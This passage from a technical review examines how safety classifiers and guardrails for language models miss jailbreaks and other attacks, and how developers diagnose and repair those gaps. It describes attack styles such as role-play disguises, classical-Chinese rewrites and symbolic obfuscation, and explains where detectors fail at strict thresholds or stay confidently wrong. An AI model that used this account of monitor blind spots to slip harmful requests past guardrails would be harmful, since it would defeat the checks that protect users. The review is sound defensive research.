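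The study also includes a small test of weighting. The researchers set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of its errors, and at one point they multiplied the weight on missed attacks by five. This reduced the standard attention probe's miss rate on harmful long inputs from 92.21% to 87.88%. The weights affected only the threshold, not the probe's training, so this is weaker evidence about reweighting than Fomin's experiment. The researchers also did not compare different numbers of epochs, so their results don't show whether longer or shorter training would have changed the gap.

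The new design still missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, which had only 41 training examples, and 42.46% of a set of automatically generated attacks that was absent from training. The attention probe had similar weaknesses even when its training included long inputs, missing 29.34% and 35.50% respectively. Splitting an input into short windows helps with length, but an attack that develops over a conversation may not be recognisable from any ten tokens.

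### Prompting the model before reading the probe

A developer can also change the activations the probe reads while keeping the probe and its labelled examples. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe then read the language model's activations at the end of this instruction. The system discards the instruction before the model replies, so the reply the user sees doesn't change.

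The researchers tested probes on three language models using 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious examples, leaving one dataset out of training at a time. The instruction raised average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, whose probe already performed well. AUC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains were on datasets where the original probe was weak. On HarmBench with Llama, for example, AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

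To find the cause of the improvement, David and Fomin tried other additions of similar length. An irrelevant fact about the ocean made almost no difference on Llama. Asking the model to sort the input into class "A" or class "B", without defining them, raised AUC by 3.6 points, nearly as much as naming the real classes. The instruction to classify seems to matter more for the ranking than the criterion does.

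The criterion did matter when the probe could flag at most 1% of benign inputs. On Llama, naming the real classes raised the attack detection rate by 19.6 percentage points, while the meaningless letters lowered it by 8.4. Results at such a strict threshold are noisy, but the real classes beat the letters on all nine datasets.

A separate measurement on Gemma suggests why the method works. David and Fomin calculated the average difference between malicious and benign activations using all attack sources except one, then used that direction to rank the attacks from the remaining source. The added text raised AUC from 0.74 to about 0.93, so it made different kinds of attack more alike in the activations. This makes it easier for a probe trained on some kinds to detect others. The added text supplies no labelled attacks, so the useful information presumably comes from the language model's own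 training. On Llama and Qwen, the direction already transferred well without the added text, so greater similarity between attacks can't fully explain the gain on Llama.

David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, don't claim to have closed the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing. Their datasets contain chat-style inputs, and they did not test multi-turn conversations or transcripts of AI agents using tools.

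### New prompts for released guard models

Developers who use someone else's classifier usually don't know what was in its training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten released guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. An IBM model that scored 56.2% on the public prompts had the smallest reported drop, 6.5 points.

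With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, far too small to explain a 57-point drop. A bigger problem is that the study's team wrote the prompts and may have favoured styles they expected the models to miss. Some of the labels are also debatable. One example asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and the reported error rates imply that most questions in its category were labelled harmful. A guard model that lets such a question through may simply be following a different policy.

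Harmful prompts also make up 93% of the new set but only 62% of the public one. A model that lets almost everything through will therefore score lower on the new set even if it detects harm equally well in both. This accounts for most of the 26-point drop for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B. Judging by Young's figures, it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. The difference in the share of harmful prompts doesn't explain the result for Qwen3Guard, whose detection of harmful prompts fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

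Contamination is another possible explanation. If the public prompts were in a model's training data, the model may have memorised their labels, and 91.0% would overstate its ability on new prompts. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a possible case, in which ProtectAI-v2, a widely used detector, had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data. Young acknowledges that the drop could come from contamination, a different distribution of prompts or overfitting to prompt style. Fomin's experiment is better evidence about coverage gaps because Fomin knew exactly which datasets each probe was trained on.

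### Attacks missed at a strict threshold

A classifier with a high AUC can still miss most attacks in practice. Suppose 5% of benign inputs score higher than every attack of a certain kind, and the other 95% score lower. The AUC for that kind of attack is 0.95. But if the developer sets the threshold so that only 1% of benign inputs cause an alarm, the classifier catches none of these attacks.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found less extreme versions of this in *Beyond AUROC*, which tested four detectors on four language models and twelve families of attack. Some detectors had a high AUC on a family but caught few of its attacks at a strict threshold. Changing a detector's reference examples could greatly improve its detection of one family, but sometimes worsened its detection of others.

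The benign data used to set thresholds also had gaps. In one case, a threshold set on curated instructions to flag 5% of benign inputs flagged 23.6% of messages from real users. Setting the threshold on real messages instead controlled false alarms better, but some families of attack still mostly escaped detection.

The detector's own confidence may give no warning either. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set a threshold for each of three released detectors on one standard dataset and kept it fixed when testing them on other kinds of input. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. However many they missed, the detectors rated the missed attacks, on average, at least 99% likely to be benign. Sending only borderline cases to human reviewers would therefore have caught very few of these attacks.

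Calibration error, a common check on confidence, would not have revealed this. It measures how far a detector's stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. For one detector and one kind of attack, it was only 0.06 over all the inputs, which looks acceptable, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The test contained 60 attacks and 778 benign inputs, so an error of 0.91 on the attacks adds only about 0.065 to the overall average.

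## How can a coverage gap be told from other causes of failure?

A developer who learns that a moderation classifier blocks harmless role-play cannot tell why from that fact alone. The training data may lack such messages, reviewers may have mislabelled them, the company may have changed its policy, or the model may be unable to distinguish them from attacks.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a rise in loss into three parts: more hard but familiar examples, a changed relationship between inputs and correct answers, and poor performance on examples that were infrequent or unseen in training. Only the last part is a coverage gap, and it doesn't distinguish between having ten training examples and having none. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) makes a related comparison for subgroups, but the developer must first choose the smallest subgroup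 and the smallest change worth reporting. If a cell is empty, the old data also have no correct answers to compare with the new ones. Because of these limits, a team also needs simpler tests.

### Count the examples and read the nearest ones

The easiest test is to count the training examples in the failing cell. The developer can then retrieve the training examples most similar to a failing message and read them. If near-copies have the opposite label, the cause is probably label noise or a change of policy. If they are labelled correctly and the classifier gets them wrong too, it has underfit. If every close neighbour of a harmless role-play message is a disguised attack, the data contain no evidence against the rule "disguised means harmful".

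Counting requires someone to define the cells. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, instead count features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model's activations. They use a language model to pick out the features relevant to the task, then compare the training data with a larger reference collection:

feature coverage = (relevant features active in the training data) / (relevant features active in the reference data)

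In experiments on detecting toxic requests, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the detector's performance. Generating examples for more of the missing features helped more than generating more examples for each feature.

The measure detects absent features better than rare ones, because a feature counts as covered if it appears in a single example. It can also miss an empty cell, which is a combination of features with no examples. The moderation data contain disguised messages and benign messages, so both features could count as covered even though no message is both disguised and benign.

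### Change the weights and watch the failing cases

The developer can next retrain the classifier with different weights on the examples most closely related to the failing cases, for example 1, 3, 10 and 30 times the normal weight. Each weight needs several runs with different random seeds, because the seed alone can change many answers. If the classifier misses plain harmful messages, the related examples are the ten plain harmful messages in the training data. Steady improvement on new plain harmful messages as the weight increases would mean that those ten contain useful information that the classifier did not learn from ordinary training.

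If reweighting doesn't improve performance, the data may lack the necessary information, or the classifier may already fit the weighted examples, so that the weights have little effect. Training accuracy on those examples helps distinguish the two. If it was already perfect, the developer should repeat the test with early stopping or subsampling. In a large comparison by Yang and colleagues, loss weights helped with rare groups but not with attributes absent from the training data.

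When the training data contains no harmless role-play, reweighting can appear to help when it hasn't. Suppose extra weight on plain benign messages raises the share of harmless role-play that passes from 5% to 40%. If the share of attacks disguised as role-play that pass also rises from 5% to 40%, the classifier has only become more lenient. The developer should therefore check how often it scores a disguised attack as more likely to be an attack than a harmless role-play message. If that figure stays near 50% at every weight, the classifier can't tell the two apart.

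### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A more direct test is to add a few labelled examples of the failing kind. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, developed it for challenge datasets, which researchers build to make language models fail. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on the original data and measure its accuracy on the original test set and the challenge test set.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples until accuracy on the original validation set has not improved for five epochs.
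3. Measure accuracy on both test sets again.

If challenge accuracy rises to near the original level and original accuracy holds, the training data probably lacked variety and the model could have learned these cases. Liu and colleagues found this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did badly when the second sentence ended with a pointless phrase such as "and true is true". Training one model on 100 such examples, equal to less than 0.03% of its original training set, closed more than 90% of the accuracy gap.

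If neither accuracy changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. This happened with misspelled words, even when the model also read individual characters. Liu and colleagues used at most 1,000 new examples, so many more might still have helped.

If training on new examples lowers accuracy on the original data, the new examples conflict with that data in some way. In a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model but substantially lowered its original accuracy. The model had probably not learned arithmetic, since three simple rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" could get 82% of that challenge set right. In a question-answering test, 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap, probably because the misleading sentence always came last and the model could learn to ignore it. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar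 trade-off between new and original accuracy for statements about tables, using 100 to 300 new examples.

These results are slightly optimistic, because Liu and colleagues reported the learning rate that did best on the challenge set. They also warn that the method is uninformative if nearly all the new examples have the same label. This is a real risk with an empty cell, because every missing example is benign by definition. A classifier fine-tuned only on harmless role-play might learn that disguised messages are safe. The developer should also add disguised attacks and test on both kinds of message. Comparing this model with a second one, fine-tuned for the same number of steps on ordinary messages, would show how much of the change comes from extra training alone.

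### How many examples does the test need?

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction, and measured the half-gain size for each task. This is the number of training examples at which a probe has made half of its eventual improvement. When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, the median half-gain size was between 7 and 17 examples for all three tasks. A few dozen examples may therefore be enough to test a similar probe for a coverage gap.

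The tasks differed in how well other kinds of conversation could replace a missing one. With real conversations, the other kinds alone delivered 95% of the improvement for high-stakes situations, 76% for harmful replies and 51% for instruction following. This resembles Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out testing, but Checkervarty also estimates how much extra data a mixed training set needs. The estimate uses K, the number of kinds, and T, the AUC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others:

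mixed examples needed per example of the right kind = 1 + 2 × (K − 1) × (1 − T)

The result is 1 if the kinds are perfectly interchangeable, and K if a probe trained on one kind performs at chance on the others. The table shows the result calculated from the median AUCs for real conversations.

| Task | Kinds | AUC on other kinds | Estimated ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 4 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
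| Harmful replies | 4 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Instruction following | 6 | 0.59 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The formula is less accurate for individual kinds, coming within a factor of two on 12 of the 14. It applies only to kinds that the developer has listed and collected, and Checkervarty tested only three tasks.

Testing with generated examples can also give a false result. Probes trained on generated conversations of the right kind levelled off at AUCs of 0.84 to 0.96, while probes trained on real ones reached 0.99 to 1.00. If generated role-play doesn't fix the moderation classifier, the developer should try real messages before concluding that the model can't learn the difference.

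### Why ordinary validation misses the gap

All these tests start from a failure that someone has noticed. Ordinary validation often fails to reveal one, because the validation set comes from the same source as the training data. If a kind of message makes up a small share of that source, a random sample needs roughly this many messages to have a 95% chance of containing at least one:

messages needed ≈ 3 / share

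If one in 5,000 messages is harmless role-play, a sample needs about 15,000 messages to be likely to include even one example, and one example is far too few to measure an error rate.

Two versions of the classifier that differ only on harmless role-play have the same loss on a validation set without such messages, as the two moderation rules did. The developer therefore can't use that loss to choose the weights or the stopping point for the missing cases. Rubachev and colleagues found with tabular models that choosing settings on familiar data can even make later predictions worse. The developer needs labelled messages from actual use, with some set aside for a final test. Even then, overall accuracy can hide the failure, as it did for Hispanic women in the COMPAS data.

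### Subgroups that nobody had labelled

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, close to an earlier published result. But a radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly use to treat the condition.

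The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the easier group dominated the overall score. The model was worst at finding untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Their images are like the plain harmful messages in the moderation example, which have the right label but lack the usual spurious feature.

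Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such subgroups:

- **Listing them in advance.** A specialist names the subgroups and labels them in the test data. This showed that a model that caught 98.1% of hip fractures caught only 90.0% of subtle ones. It misses any subgroup that the specialist doesn't think of.
- **Reviewing errors.** This is how the radiologist found the drains. It depends on someone noticing a pattern, which is difficult if the subgroup is very rare.
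- **Clustering.** A program groups images by the model's internal features and compares error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error one. On X-rays of bones and joints, however, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

Error reviews and clustering can reveal a subgroup only if the test data contains examples of it. A developer can also find subgroups with no examples by checking for each one on a specialist's list.

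This search has to come before most reweighting. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that methods such as GroupDRO assume someone has already identified the groups. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking relevant subgroups in test data so that developers can evaluate each one separately.

### What novelty measures can miss

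Novelty measures score how far an input lies from the training data in a model's internal representation, without requiring a list of subgroups. One example is the density test that Li and colleagues used on materials, which tracked error only on average.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows why distance can be misleading. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by how far they were from the training classes in the network's feature space. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. To recognise cats, the network only had to tell them from vehicles, so it had not learned the features that separate cats from dogs.

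The same could happen with harmless role-play. A classifier that has learned to treat disguised messages as harmful may represent a harmless disguised message almost exactly like a disguised attack. The harmless message then looks familiar because the classifier does not use the content that makes it different.

Larger models reduce this problem but don't remove it. In a test with unfamiliar images similar to the familiar ones, even the largest model's features for the two groups overlapped so much that a classifier trained on examples of both fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUC. Using only the most informative directions in the features raised the AUC of a standard distance measure by more than 10 points on average. But those directions differed between sets of unfamiliar images, so a developer would need examples from the gap to find them.

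A model can still get unfamiliar inputs right, as with most of the missing elements in the materials study. A developer who treated every unfamiliar input as a failure would collect many examples the model didn't need.

A detector of unusual inputs can also miss new content that reads like ordinary text. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that retrains when its detector flags unusual inputs. It reached F1 scores above 92 out of 100 on three new kinds of jailbreak from real traffic. On two new categories of misinformation, which read like ordinary text, the detector never triggered retraining, and the scores were 18.8 and 70.1. Ming and colleagues' own production system also measures distance in meaning, but people review what it finds.

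### Matching the symptom to a remedy

Applied to the moderation classifier, the tests suggest the following causes and remedies.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It misses plain harmful messages, including the ten in training | Rare cell, neglected in training | Reweight or oversample the ten, with early stopping |
| It gets those ten right but misses new plain harmful messages | Rare cell, memorised | Subsample the common cells and collect more plain harmful messages |
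| It blocks harmless role-play, and new examples fix this while weights don't | Empty cell | Add harmless role-play and disguised attacks |
| It still blocks harmless role-play after training on varied, real examples | Model can't separate the two kinds | Change the model or the features it uses |
| New examples fix role-play, but disguised attacks start to pass | One-sided or too uniform new examples | Add more varied examples with both labels |
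| Near-copies of a failing message carry the opposite label | Label noise or a changed policy | Correct the labels |
| It makes many errors in the common cells, even in training | Underfitting | Train for longer or use a larger model |

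## What repairs a safety classifier after a failure is found?

The most direct way to repair an empty cell is to add labelled examples of the missing kind. The security company Sangfor does this routinely for a guardrail that screens its customers' AI traffic in Chinese and English. Ming and colleagues describe six successive updates to the guardrail between April and June 2026, each in response to a kind of message it was handling badly. They tested every version on all six kinds, so their results cover each failure before and after the training data included examples of it.

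### One update, step by step

The guardrail is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels each conversation harmful or benign. The first version, v0, was trained on about 200,000 records. An update has six steps:

1. Sangfor's security staff confirm a failure. They collect at least 30 examples and describe in writing where the line between harmful and benign falls.
2. Several language models generate about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful and half benign.
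3. An automated checker tests whether each label is right and whether the batch is varied enough. It sends faulty examples back for repair.
4. The current guardrail labels each remaining example eight times. The system keeps every hard example, meaning one that the guardrail gets wrong at least once or is unsure about, and discards many of the easy ones.
5. The system trains a new model on all the data kept so far, starting from the original base model, for 1.5 epochs.
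6. The new model goes into use if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates more data. In all other cases, the model goes through an extra training stage.

A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra stage, and about two of those hours are human work. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours to do the same by hand.

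The second step depends on what is new about the threat. If attackers have found a new disguise for familiar requests, a language model works out rewriting rules from the collected examples and applies them to undisguised messages from Sangfor's pool of more than 100,000 labelled messages. Rewriting doesn't change whether a message is harmful or benign, so the batch contains disguised messages of both kinds.

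If the content itself is new, the benign half consists of messages on the same topic with a legitimate purpose. For gambling, a harmful message might ask for betting advice, while a benign one might ask how to discourage gambling. If the benign messages were unrelated, the guardrail could classify every example correctly just by recognising the topic.

### Scores before and after the new examples

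The scores are F1 scores, calculated from precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages flagged):

F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Bold in the table marks the update that added examples of that threat.

| Version | Classical Chinese | Territorial misinformation | Physical-harm misinformation | Gambling | Role-play | Symbolic obfuscation |
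|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 72.68 | 21.56 | 60.96 | 52.42 | 84.13 | 57.95 |
| v1 | **96.65** | 24.62 | 71.29 | 58.05 | 86.82 | 57.40 |
| v2 | 96.11 | **98.98** | 70.00 | 55.46 | 84.77 | 62.85 |
| v3 | 95.56 | 98.85 | **99.21** | 59.97 | 87.05 | 64.69 |
| v4 | 95.23 | 99.36 | 99.61 | **98.61** | 87.33 | 66.61 |
| v5 | 96.41 | 98.99 | 99.21 | 99.03 | **98.44** | 68.67 |
| v6 | 96.24 | 99.12 | 99.22 | 98.20 | 97.87 | **97.00** |

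Retraining the classifier on examples of other threats helped somewhat, but adding examples of the threat itself helped more. The first update, on requests rewritten in classical Chinese, raised the classifier's score on territorial misinformation (false claims about which country a place belongs to) by only 3 points. The second added examples of territorial misinformation and raised that score by 74. The score on symbolic obfuscation, which disguises requests as mathematics, rose about 11 points over the first five updates and another 28 in the sixth, which added examples of it.

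Larger model size alone did not solve the problem. Eight publicly available guardrails with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters all scored below 28 on territorial misinformation. This comparison is a little unfair because Sangfor's categories follow the content rules where it operates, and other developers may never have meant to block such claims. In a better test, Ming and colleagues repeated the whole sequence of updates with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their scores on territorial misinformation rose from between 16 and 21 to above 98.

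F1 can hide a serious fault. Version v0 scored 84.13 on role-play but flagged 66.9% of the benign role-play messages in the test set. This is the failure from the moderation example, but in a product that customers were using. The score stayed high because two thirds of the test messages were harmful, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored about 80. After the role-play update, the guardrail flagged 1.7% of the benign messages and still caught 97.7% of the harmful ones. The test set concentrates on difficult messages, so the false positive rate for ordinary role-play was probably lower, both before and after the update.

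Ming and colleagues also tested the final version on three published attacks it wasn't trained on, where it scored between 92.4 and 97.1. These test sets contain only harmful messages, so precision is always 100%, and the scores mean it caught about 86% to 94% of the attacks. The results are good evidence that the guardrail learned more than Sangfor's own examples, but they don't measure false alarms.

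### What weighting can do once the examples exist

The fourth step is a form of subsampling. On gambling, v0 missed more than half of the harmful messages, so most of the hard examples were harmful. The published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard benign ones. The system keeps all of these and adds some easy examples, sampling at a higher rate from the label that the old guardrail handled better. Ming and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives.

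| Examples kept | Gambling: examples | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: examples | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 97.32 | 4,000 | 98.46 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 90.06 | 1,674 | 89.37 |
| Hard, with a higher rate of easy ones for the label handled worse | 2,980 | 94.00 | 2,368 | 97.26 |
| Hard, with a higher rate of easy ones for the label handled better | 2,740 | 98.61 | 2,235 | 98.44 |

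Keeping only the hard examples lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points compared with Sangfor's method. On gambling, the false positive rate rose from 1.5% to 8.8%, probably because the guardrail had too few benign examples. The drop on role-play may be smaller than reported. The published recall and false positive rate for that run imply an F1 of about 93.6 instead of 89.4, which would make the drop about 5 points.

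Concentrating training on the model's mistakes can therefore make the model worse, even when the data cover the threat. But the first row matters more for the choice between new data and new weights. Training on the whole batch without rebalancing raised the gambling score from 52.4 to 97.3. Rebalancing added another 1.3 points on gambling and nothing on role-play, and its main benefit was a smaller training set.

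The extra training stage tests weighting differently. It runs GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, for three epochs on all the accumulated data. Penalties are largest for examples the model keeps getting wrong, and larger for missed attacks than for false alarms. Two of the six updates needed this stage.

In the role-play update, this stage raised the score on role-play from 93.46 to 98.44 and the scores on the four earlier threats by 1.4 to 2.7 points. The score on symbolic obfuscation, which still had no examples in the data, fell from 73.19 to 68.67. But in the first update, the stage raised the score on physical-harm misinformation from 69.35 to 71.29, although that threat had no examples yet either. Two cases going in opposite directions don't establish a pattern for threats missing from the data. The stage also changes the training objective, so the results don't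 isolate the effect of reweighting.

### From one reported attack to a thousand variants

Sangfor's approach builds on an idea from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one successful example. For each of six attack strategies, a language model summarised the example and then made 1,000 attempts to write similar attacks with other harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned a guard model on these variants and on ordinary user messages.

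With one observed example per strategy, new attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. The repair carried over much less completely to variants that the researchers had kept out of the training data, such as messages in a different code from the one used in training. Those attacks succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before.

In the same experiment, the researchers also compared oversampling directly with adding new examples. In one version, they generated no variants and repeated the observed attack until the dataset was as large as the one with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Attacks then succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and changed attacks, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. The two guard models' training datasets were the same size, so the difference came from what the examples contained.

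This method needs a language model that can write realistic examples of the missing kind. Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that arose between April and June. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text for training language models. Like the guardrail, the generating models had a gap in this language, and they wrote it poorly. Two rounds of generated data failed, and Sangfor's staff took over.

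Peng and colleagues also point out that this kind of repair suits failures with limited consequences. The developer can respond only after seeing an attack. If one harmful answer could cause serious damage, fixing the classifier afterwards is too late.

### Finding new threats automatically

A repair can't start until the failure is detected. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate detection in *AdaptiveGuard*. Their guardrail, a small classifier built on the language model GPT-2, compares its internal representation of each input with the average representations of safe and unsafe training examples. An input that is unusually far from both triggers an update.

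In their tests, the detector flagged 95.5% of attacks from ten known families. These attacks look odd because they use codes, program text or elaborate instructions, unlike the misinformation that the detector missed in Ming and colleagues' comparison. On the other four threats in that comparison, the detector flagged only 20–60% of the batch. Ming and colleagues gave the method the whole batch anyway, so its scores on those threats are better than they would have been with only what its detector flagged.

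Sangfor's detector compares each conversation's meaning with the ten nearest training examples, and staff review any group of at least 30 unusual conversations. Even so, Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor learns of new harmful categories mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for gambling help getting through.

### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

If a classifier could label its own new training data, it would need fewer expensive human labels. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign messages dated from February to December 2023. They first trained a detector on one month of human-labelled messages and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

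They then retrained the detector every week. The current version labelled that week's messages, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of benign messages, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of attacks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Retraining on human labels also caught 99.7%.

This works when attacks change slowly. If the detector still recognises a slightly altered attack, the new wording enters the training data with the right label and helps it recognise the next alteration. The method therefore adds new inputs, whereas further epochs would only repeat the old data. But the detector's mistakes also enter the training data. If the moderation classifier blocks harmless role-play, it will label those messages harmful, and the next version will learn the same mistake from more examples.

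The method also needs enough human labels to start with. With one week of human labels instead of a month, and a threshold that flagged 0.3% of benign messages, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of attacks, compared with 99.8% for human labels. Retraining only on the half of the data about which the detector was least certain lowered the share of attacks caught from 99.8% to 97.8% when the threshold flagged 1% of benign messages. The unchanged detector caught 98.0%. As with Sangfor's hard examples, the easy cases were useful. Here the uncertain cases probably also had the least reliable labels.

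The self-trained detector still performed poorly on wholly new attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attack methods that were absent from the dataset. Of the attacks that drew a harmful reply, it caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other. Their dataset may also make jailbreaks seem to change more slowly than they do, since about 3,000 of its jailbreaks come from 76 templates combined with different harmful requests.

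For these new attacks, they built a second system that tests messages on a language model. It takes a message that has drawn a harmful reply, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and sends each version to the model. If the replies cover at least five types of harm, the system treats the original message as a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful attacks from one new method and 79% from the other. Analysts could then add these messages to the detector's training data. The second system did worse than the detector on familiar attacks, and it can act only after a model has given a harmful reply.

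### Rewriting old cases in new formats

A guardrail trained on single prompts may fail when a familiar harmful request appears in a new format, such as a log of an AI agent using tools. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,000 labelled cases from public datasets as conversations, agent logs and logs of several agents working together. With the original prompts and replies, this gave 8,482 training examples.

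They fine-tuned a guardrail with 600 million parameters on these examples and tested it on three benchmarks with unfamiliar log formats or rules. They also added two terms to the loss, one that makes the model's representations of the same case in different formats more similar and one that penalises unwarranted confidence.

| Training | Agent logs | Agent logs with a written policy | Interactions with changing rules |
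|---|---|---|---|
| Original guardrail | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| Fine-tuned on the rewritten cases | 46.67 | 55.02 | 65.50 |
| The same, with both added loss terms | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |

On average, ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten cases accounts for about 32 of the 45 points gained, and the added terms account for the other 13. The first of those terms uses information about which examples describe the same case. Ordinary training ignores this information, and weighting the examples separately would not express it.

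Leaving one format out of the training data reduced the scores by less than 5 points, even when the missing format was agent logs. The remaining formats seem to have filled most of the gap, as neighbouring elements did in the materials experiments. A guardrail that flags everything has an F1 of about 67 on a test set that is half harmful, so a developer would also want to know the false positive rates. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the method works for new kinds of harm.

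### Over-blocking

A repair that uses only attacks can teach a classifier to block too much. Yang and colleagues' tests show how hard this can be to detect. For each of ten attack families, they updated their guardrail on harmful prompts alone and then measured how many new attacks it caught. The guardrail caught every new attack when the update could change all of its parameters.

However, its F1 score on ordinary prompts was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. That test set had 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, a guardrail that flagged all 954 would score 0.803, so the updated guardrail may have been blocking nearly everything. With LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and freezes the rest, the score was 0.85 and the guardrail still caught 99% of attacks on average.

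Neither test included harmless messages in the same disguises as the attacks. A guardrail that had learned to block every message in code would get a perfect score on the attack test and do no worse on ordinary prompts. Peng and colleagues also measured false alarms on ordinary user messages. Their best method raised the refusal rate only slightly, but they note that the guard model had trained on messages from the same collection, which probably helped. Sangfor's tests are stronger here because they include benign messages that closely resemble each threat.

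Over-blocking has also affected large AI companies. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an early prototype resisted jailbreaks well but refused too many harmless queries and was expensive to run. A later version greatly reduced both problems with similar protection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for a newer system. For a service that receives a million harmless messages a day, that would be about 500 refusals.

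### Forgetting earlier repairs

A classifier can also lose old abilities as it learns new ones. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, fine-tuned guardrails on five groups of threats, one group after another. The guardrails became worse at identifying which kinds of harm a message contained. As an alternative, the researchers trained a separate small classifier for each group and left the earlier ones unchanged. A router, another small model, selected which classifiers examined each message. This system kept more of its earlier performance.

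Separate classifiers may not be necessary if the developer still has the old data. Mo and colleagues trained a single model on all the groups together, and its F1 score averaged 70.5 across the categories of harm, compared with 71.0 for their system of separate classifiers. Most of the forgetting therefore seems to come from training on one group at a time. Even the system of separate classifiers needs some old examples, because each update retrains its router on a fifth of the data from every group.

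Sangfor avoids the problem by retraining from the base model on all the data it has kept. Over six updates, its scores rose on five of six public safety benchmarks and fell by 0.24 points on the other. The score on that benchmark had dropped from 77.8 to 73.8 with the gambling update before mostly recovering, and a team that tested only the new threat would have missed the drop. Pham and colleagues trained only on their 1,000 rewritten cases, and their guardrail's F1 on ordinary prompts and replies fell by an average of just 0.35 points. Their data included the original prompts and replies alongside the new formats, which may have limited the forgetting.

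### Repairs that fit only the reported example

A classifier may learn to block the exact messages in a report without learning what made them harmful. The developer can detect this only by testing the classifier on messages that differ from the ones used for the repair. Splitting the reported messages at random isn't enough, because near-copies of the same attack can end up in both the training and the test data.

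*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a stricter method. Staff put all variants from one attack campaign, along with related conversations and near-duplicates, in the same part of the data. They use one part to propose changes and other parts to decide whether to accept them. A limit on the number of examples from each source keeps one attacker from dominating the test data. Ming and colleagues similarly exclude from their test sets the 30 or more examples that start an update.

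Passing a test on new messages does not guarantee that a repair improved the classifier. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) simulated 100 repairs, each with up to four attempts and 300 labelled messages per attempt. A check on another 300 messages accepted 79 of the repairs, but only 44 of those increased the share of harmful messages caught on held-out data. The check had a tolerance of five percentage points, so a repair could pass without improving anything.

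Small test sets add to the uncertainty. If a classifier catches 80% of the 150 harmful messages in a 300-message test set, the margin of error on that rate is about six points either way. A developer who tries several repairs and keeps the one with the best score could easily choose one that scored best by chance.

### Repairs outside the training data

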